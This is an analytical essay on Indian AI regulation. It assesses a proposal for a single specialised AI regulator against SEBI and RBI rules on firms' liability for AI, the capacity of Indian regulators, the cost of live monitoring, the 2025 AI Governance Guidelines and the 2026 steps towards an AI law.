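India's financial regulators have put responsibility on the firm that uses the tool. SEBI's Regulation 16C, which TaxGuru reproduces in full, came into force in February 2025. It makes any firm that SEBI regulates "solely responsible" for the output of the AI tools it relies on, whether it built or bought them, and however little it uses them. The text contains no exception for firms that took reasonable care. In a memorandum to SEBI's board, *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, officials said they expected the rule to bring "more seriousness" to the way firms use AI, which is the same reasoning as skin in the game.

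The regulation lets SEBI act against the firm but gives investors no new right to compensation and places no duty on the developer. *Accountability for AI and ML outcomes in regulated entities* (Miglani, 2025) interprets the regulation as shifting the entire responsibility onto the users of AI systems. Malik adds that boards can't transfer that responsibility to a vendor by contract. A broker can presumably still demand repayment from its supplier under their contract, which puts it in the same position as the strictly liable bank in the example.

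The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, regulates bank loans. In August 2026 its governor told banks that they, not the algorithm, are ultimately responsible for decisions (Raj, 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*). On 3 December the RBI issued guidance that calls for independent validation of models from outside providers (EconoTimes, *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*). Such validation would help the bank in the example judge whether the developer's testing was adequate.

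An RBI committee had already suggested combining compensation with leniency in 2025. According to CoinGeek's summary, financial firms would remain accountable for customers' losses, but supervisors would be more lenient about a first failure if the firm had safeguards such as audits and incident reporting. This leniency would not cover repeated violations or gross negligence. The proposal is more precise than anything in the working paper, and it gives firms a reason to report their failures.

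A borrower who is refused a loan has less recourse under general law. The Consumer Protection Act 2019 covers deficient services, but she would first have to show that she counts as the bank's consumer, which may be hard if she paid it nothing. The Act's product liability chapter makes manufacturers liable for defective designs. But it defines a product in terms of physical goods, which fits software poorly, and it excludes purely economic loss, the kind of loss the riders suffered.

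The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. In the example, the data is accurate but the model misreads it. Penalties under the Act go to the government, not the victim. The rules issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of the Act's duties.

This leaves open what happens when the operator is the state. A government department could use a similar model to decide who receives a welfare payment, and neither SEBI nor the RBI would supervise it. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) argues that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. The lawyer Sandeep G, analysing the working paper in *Potential approach for Artificial Intelligence governance in India*, expected any new rules to cover public agencies.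 Sanyal and colleagues don't say whether a ministry would count as an operator under their liability protocols.

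## The specialised regulator and India's capacity to run one

Sanyal and colleagues propose a new national regulator to enforce the factsheets, audits, incident reports and liability protocols, and describe it in about a page. They call it a "dynamic task force" of experts, with a mandate broad enough to let it act without bureaucratic delay. It would look out for new dangers and revise its rules with advice from industry and academia. It would also monitor AI systems in real time and keep the national registries.

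In a July 2025 podcast, Sanyal also called for an independent body with the power to order explainability audits, according to Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025). He wanted AI in finance kept apart from AI in infrastructure, so that one failure couldn't stop both, and he wanted foreign companies operating in India to explain how their systems work.

An independent regulator needs a statute, secure terms for its members and a reliable income, unlike a task force, which usually borrows its staff from ministries and disbands when the job is done. SEBI has a statute and its own income, but it is less independent than Sanyal's comparison implies. The central government appoints its chair, can give it binding directions on policy, and can take over its board for up to six months.

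Sanyal and colleagues don't say how they would settle any of the following:

| Matter | SEBI's arrangement | Choice for an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The SEBI Act 1992 | A new statute, or powers borrowed from existing laws |
| Appointments | The government appoints the chair; two ministries and the central bank have seats on the board | Whether the ministry that promotes AI also picks its regulator |
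| Funding | Largely fees from the market | Fees from AI companies, or an annual grant that ministers could cut |
| Penalties | For insider trading, up to ₹250 million or three times the profit, whichever is higher | What to base fines on when a harmful system earned nothing |
| Appeals | A specialist tribunal, then the Supreme Court | An existing tribunal or a new one |

Sanyal and his co-authors criticise Britain's plan for failing to define how its central regulatory function would work, which left questions about resources and accountability. Their own plan is open to the same criticism. Their survey of national policies also has no section on India, where the new body would have to fit in among the RBI, SEBI and other regulators. They don't say whose decision would stand if the RBI were satisfied with a bank's credit model but the AI regulator wanted it switched off.

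The promise to "recalibrate regulations in real-time" also needs limits. A company can't obey a rule that changes overnight, and SEBI, despite its experience, took more than four years to bring its algorithmic trading rules fully into effect. Parliament could set the main duties and penalties and let the regulator revise technical limits at short notice. Emergency orders could lapse after 90 days unless the regulator consults on and confirms them.

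### How long it takes to build a regulator

The government created SEBI by a resolution in April 1988, without statutory powers. Parliament passed the SEBI Act in 1992. An amendment in 1995 let SEBI impose fines and created the appeals tribunal. Another in 2002 added powers of search and seizure and much larger fines, and a third in 2014 let SEBI attach the property of people who don't pay. SEBI took 26 years to acquire the powers that make it a plausible model, and Parliament granted many of them only after a scandal showed that SEBI lacked them.

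An AI regulator could move faster by copying a finished statute, but newer Indian regulators have still been slow to start. Parliament passed the Competition Act in 2002, but after a court challenge over the Competition Commission's make-up and a round of amendments, the commission didn't begin enforcing the law against anti-competitive conduct until May 2009. Its chair's retirement in October 2022 left it one member short of a quorum. Merger approvals stalled until the government let the remaining members act in February 2023, and the commission didn't get a permanent chair until May.

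The Data Protection Board is closer in subject to an AI regulator. Parliament provided for it in August 2023, and the government formally established it in November 2025. About a week earlier, the official *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) had suggested giving the board a seat on a new AI policy group, which would have added to its work.

India also has an AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025 as a network of research institutions around a central hub. Under the Guidelines, it tests AI systems, drafts standards and advises regulators, but it can't compel a company to do anything. The Guidelines recommend that the government give the institute "adequate resources", and list "constraints on regulatory capacity" among the reasons for relying on coordination between existing bodies.

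SEBI is evidence that India can build a capable regulator over time, so these delays don't show that it can't run one for AI. But they do undermine the idea that a new body would be quick because it is new. Even an agile regulator can't issue an order while its chair is vacant, so rules that force the government to fill vacancies by a deadline would do more for speed than a broad mandate.

### What live monitoring would require

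Stock exchanges do the initial market surveillance for SEBI, but an AI regulator would have to monitor every AI system itself. The number of these systems is growing quickly.

Suppose the regulator monitors 1,000 AI systems, each producing 100,000 outputs a day, for a total of 100 million. If one output in a million breaches a boundary, there are 100 real breaches a day. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. It then produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If an official can check 50 alerts a day, the regulator needs about 200 people working only on alerts, while SEBI has roughly a thousand officers for all its work.

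With better monitors, the regulator would need fewer officials, but someone would still have to define a breach in terms a machine can measure. Engineers can do this for a program that controls a power grid because they know the safe range for voltage and frequency, but there is no comparable measure for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

Another difficulty is that software failures can spread faster than a regulator can respond. In the podcast, Sanyal pointed to the previous year's outages, when a faulty update halted airports and cash machines. He almost certainly meant the July 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike. The company withdrew it in under 80 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, so alerting a regulator in Delhi would have changed little. A rule requiring companies to release such updates to a few customers first would have limited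 the damage, and a regulator can write that rule without predicting which update will fail.

It would therefore make sense for the state to do live monitoring only of systems where failures spread fast and the danger signs can be measured, such as power grids and payment networks. Companies running other systems could monitor them themselves, keep the logs and report serious breaches. This would be affordable, but the regulator would have to decide in advance which systems matter most, which is a simple form of the risk classification that Sanyal rejects.

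A regulator can fine a foreign company that has offices and revenue in India. If the company only offers a chatbot over the internet, the regulator's main threat is to block the service, which also harms its Indian users. The government can already block websites on grounds such as national security and public order, but not for refusing to explain an algorithm. Sanyal's proposal would need a new legal power, and perhaps a requirement that large foreign providers appoint a representative in India.

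### One regulator or several

Sanyal and colleagues concede that sectoral regulators know their industries and can adapt rules to them. They still prefer one common regulator because AI is pervasive and its systems are closely connected. If a bank, a hospital and a school all use products built on the same model, and that model has a hidden flaw, each sector's regulator may see only a few odd cases. A single body could connect these cases, test the model once and warn everybody. It could also cover uses that no sectoral regulator clearly owns, such as hiring software, and a dozen agencies would not have to compete for the same few specialists.

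One argument for sectoral regulators is that whether an error matters depends on what the system is for, and a central bank understands a wrongly refused loan better than a general AI agency would. Sectoral regulators also have inspectors, legal powers and working relationships with the companies they supervise. The RBI and SEBI have already told financial firms that they are responsible for the AI they use, while a new regulator would still need a statute.

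India's shortage of regulatory capacity is an argument both for and against a specialised regulator. The Guidelines imply that it's a reason not to spend years building another agency. But if regulators already lack technical staff, asking each of them to supervise AI separately will spread those staff even more thinly.

Sanyal's plan to keep AI systems separate complicates his case for a single regulator. If engineers really kept AI in finance apart from AI in infrastructure, most failures would fall under one sectoral regulator, and a central body would mainly have to enforce the separation. A central body is needed most if the systems can't be separated, which Matthan believed was true of most existing ones.

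Officials had also proposed a single authority before Sanyal's paper. In July 2023 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, itself a sectoral regulator, recommended an independent statutory body for all sectors, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. A separate group from government, industry and academia would advise it. The telecom regulator also wanted binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people, so a country can have both a specialist AI regulator and rules that vary with risk.

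India would probably do better to divide the work between its sectoral regulators and a central technical unit. The sectoral regulators would stay in charge of how firms in their industries use AI. The central unit, perhaps grown out of the AI Safety Institute, would test widely shared models, keep the registries and lend experts to the other regulators. It would need two powers the institute lacks: to demand access to a model, and to act where no other regulator has authority. This body would be smaller than the one Sanyal wants. The government could start with the advisory work while Parliament debates the powers, much as SEBI began in 1988.

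### Indian policy since the working paper

Official policy initially favoured coordination among existing bodies over a specialised regulator. In January 2025 MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry, published a government subcommittee's draft that took this approach. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, and a second committee turned it into the Guidelines of November 2025.

That committee decided that India didn't need a separate AI law "at this stage". India would generally regulate the uses of AI through the relevant sectoral regulators and leave the underlying technology alone. The committee took up several of the problems that concern Sanyal, but mostly chose gentler tools:

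| Sanyal and colleagues, 2024 | *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025 |
|---|---|
| One specialist regulator | An inter-ministerial group, with enforcement by sectoral regulators |
| No advance sorting by risk | A risk classification designed for India |
| Mandatory factsheets and audits | Voluntary transparency reports and self-certification, with possible mandatory rules later |
| Mandatory incident reports and a registry of unforeseen events | A national incident database that encourages reports "without the threat of penalties" |
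| Liability fixed in advance for developers and operators | Graded liability, based on function, expected risk and due diligence |
| Manual overrides | Human oversight at critical points, with automatic circuit breakers where people are too slow |

The Guidelines improve on the working paper in two ways. Confidential reporting without penalties reduces the conflict between asking companies to report failures and punishing them for those failures. The committee also recognised that people can't supervise high-speed trading directly, which was Matthan's objection to manual overrides. Graded liability, however, weakens "skin in the game", because a company that took reasonable care could escape much of the responsibility.

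Most of the new safeguards in the Guidelines are voluntary, and the committee told regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary. Existing laws still bind AI companies, but the Press Information Bureau (2025), which issues government statements, overstated the Guidelines' force when it said in December that they don't allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI.

The government announced on 13 April 2026 that it had set up the coordinating body as the AI Governance and Economic Group, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The committee had suggested the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as chair and seats for regulators including SEBI, the RBI and the Competition Commission. The membership list in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* instead has the IT minister as chair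 and includes no regulators. Leaving them out is strange, because the group is supposed to coordinate their work. A committee of academics, industry figures and policy specialists advises the group, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

The group must also sort AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on available data and skills, the state of the law and how well workers could adjust. These labels measure readiness more than danger, but officials would still make the kind of advance judgement Sanyal distrusts.

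Little of this shows that Sanyal influenced the government. The Guidelines credit an RBI committee for their principles and use the OECD's definition of an AI incident. Vikaspedia traces the new group to the Guidelines and the Economic Survey. The one personal link is Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras whom Sanyal and his colleagues thank in their paper, and who sat on the subcommittee behind the first draft of the Guidelines. He may have carried ideas between the paper and the Guidelines, but incident databases and circuit breakers were familiar before either document. In July 2025, Sanyal complained that AI regulation had been "completely sidelined".

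### The turn towards a law

By spring 2026 officials were talking about binding rules. Unnamed officials told Rediff (*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026) that the group would probably push for a single legal framework with boundaries that AI products must not cross. The framework would apply to every company offering AI in India. Both points resemble Sanyal's proposals, though the officials didn't attribute them to him.

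The IT secretary, S. Krishnan, wrote the foreword to the Guidelines, which found a separate AI law unnecessary. Eight months later he said the time for one had probably come, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said his ministry could prepare a draft but wouldn't predict when a law might follow. The committee had placed new laws in the long-term part of its action plan, so he was raising the idea earlier than planned. In September Pattanaik urged India to borrow the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, the feature Sanyal most wants India to avoid.

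On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he emphasised safety and deepfakes, and said legislation alone couldn't govern AI. He wanted a "techno-legal" solution, in which engineers build legal requirements into AI systems. He also said industry must take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks. That is compatible with Sanyal's views on accountability, but it isn't a commitment to a specialist regulator.

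The consultation paper missed its original deadline. By 23 October it was due in the "coming weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). On 6 December, about a month after the deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on advances in the most capable models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

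Sanyal could fairly cite that explanation to support his case against forecasting. But the ministry doesn't have to wait for the models to stabilise before asking who should regulate them, who should appoint and pay the regulator, and what the regulator may order a company to do.
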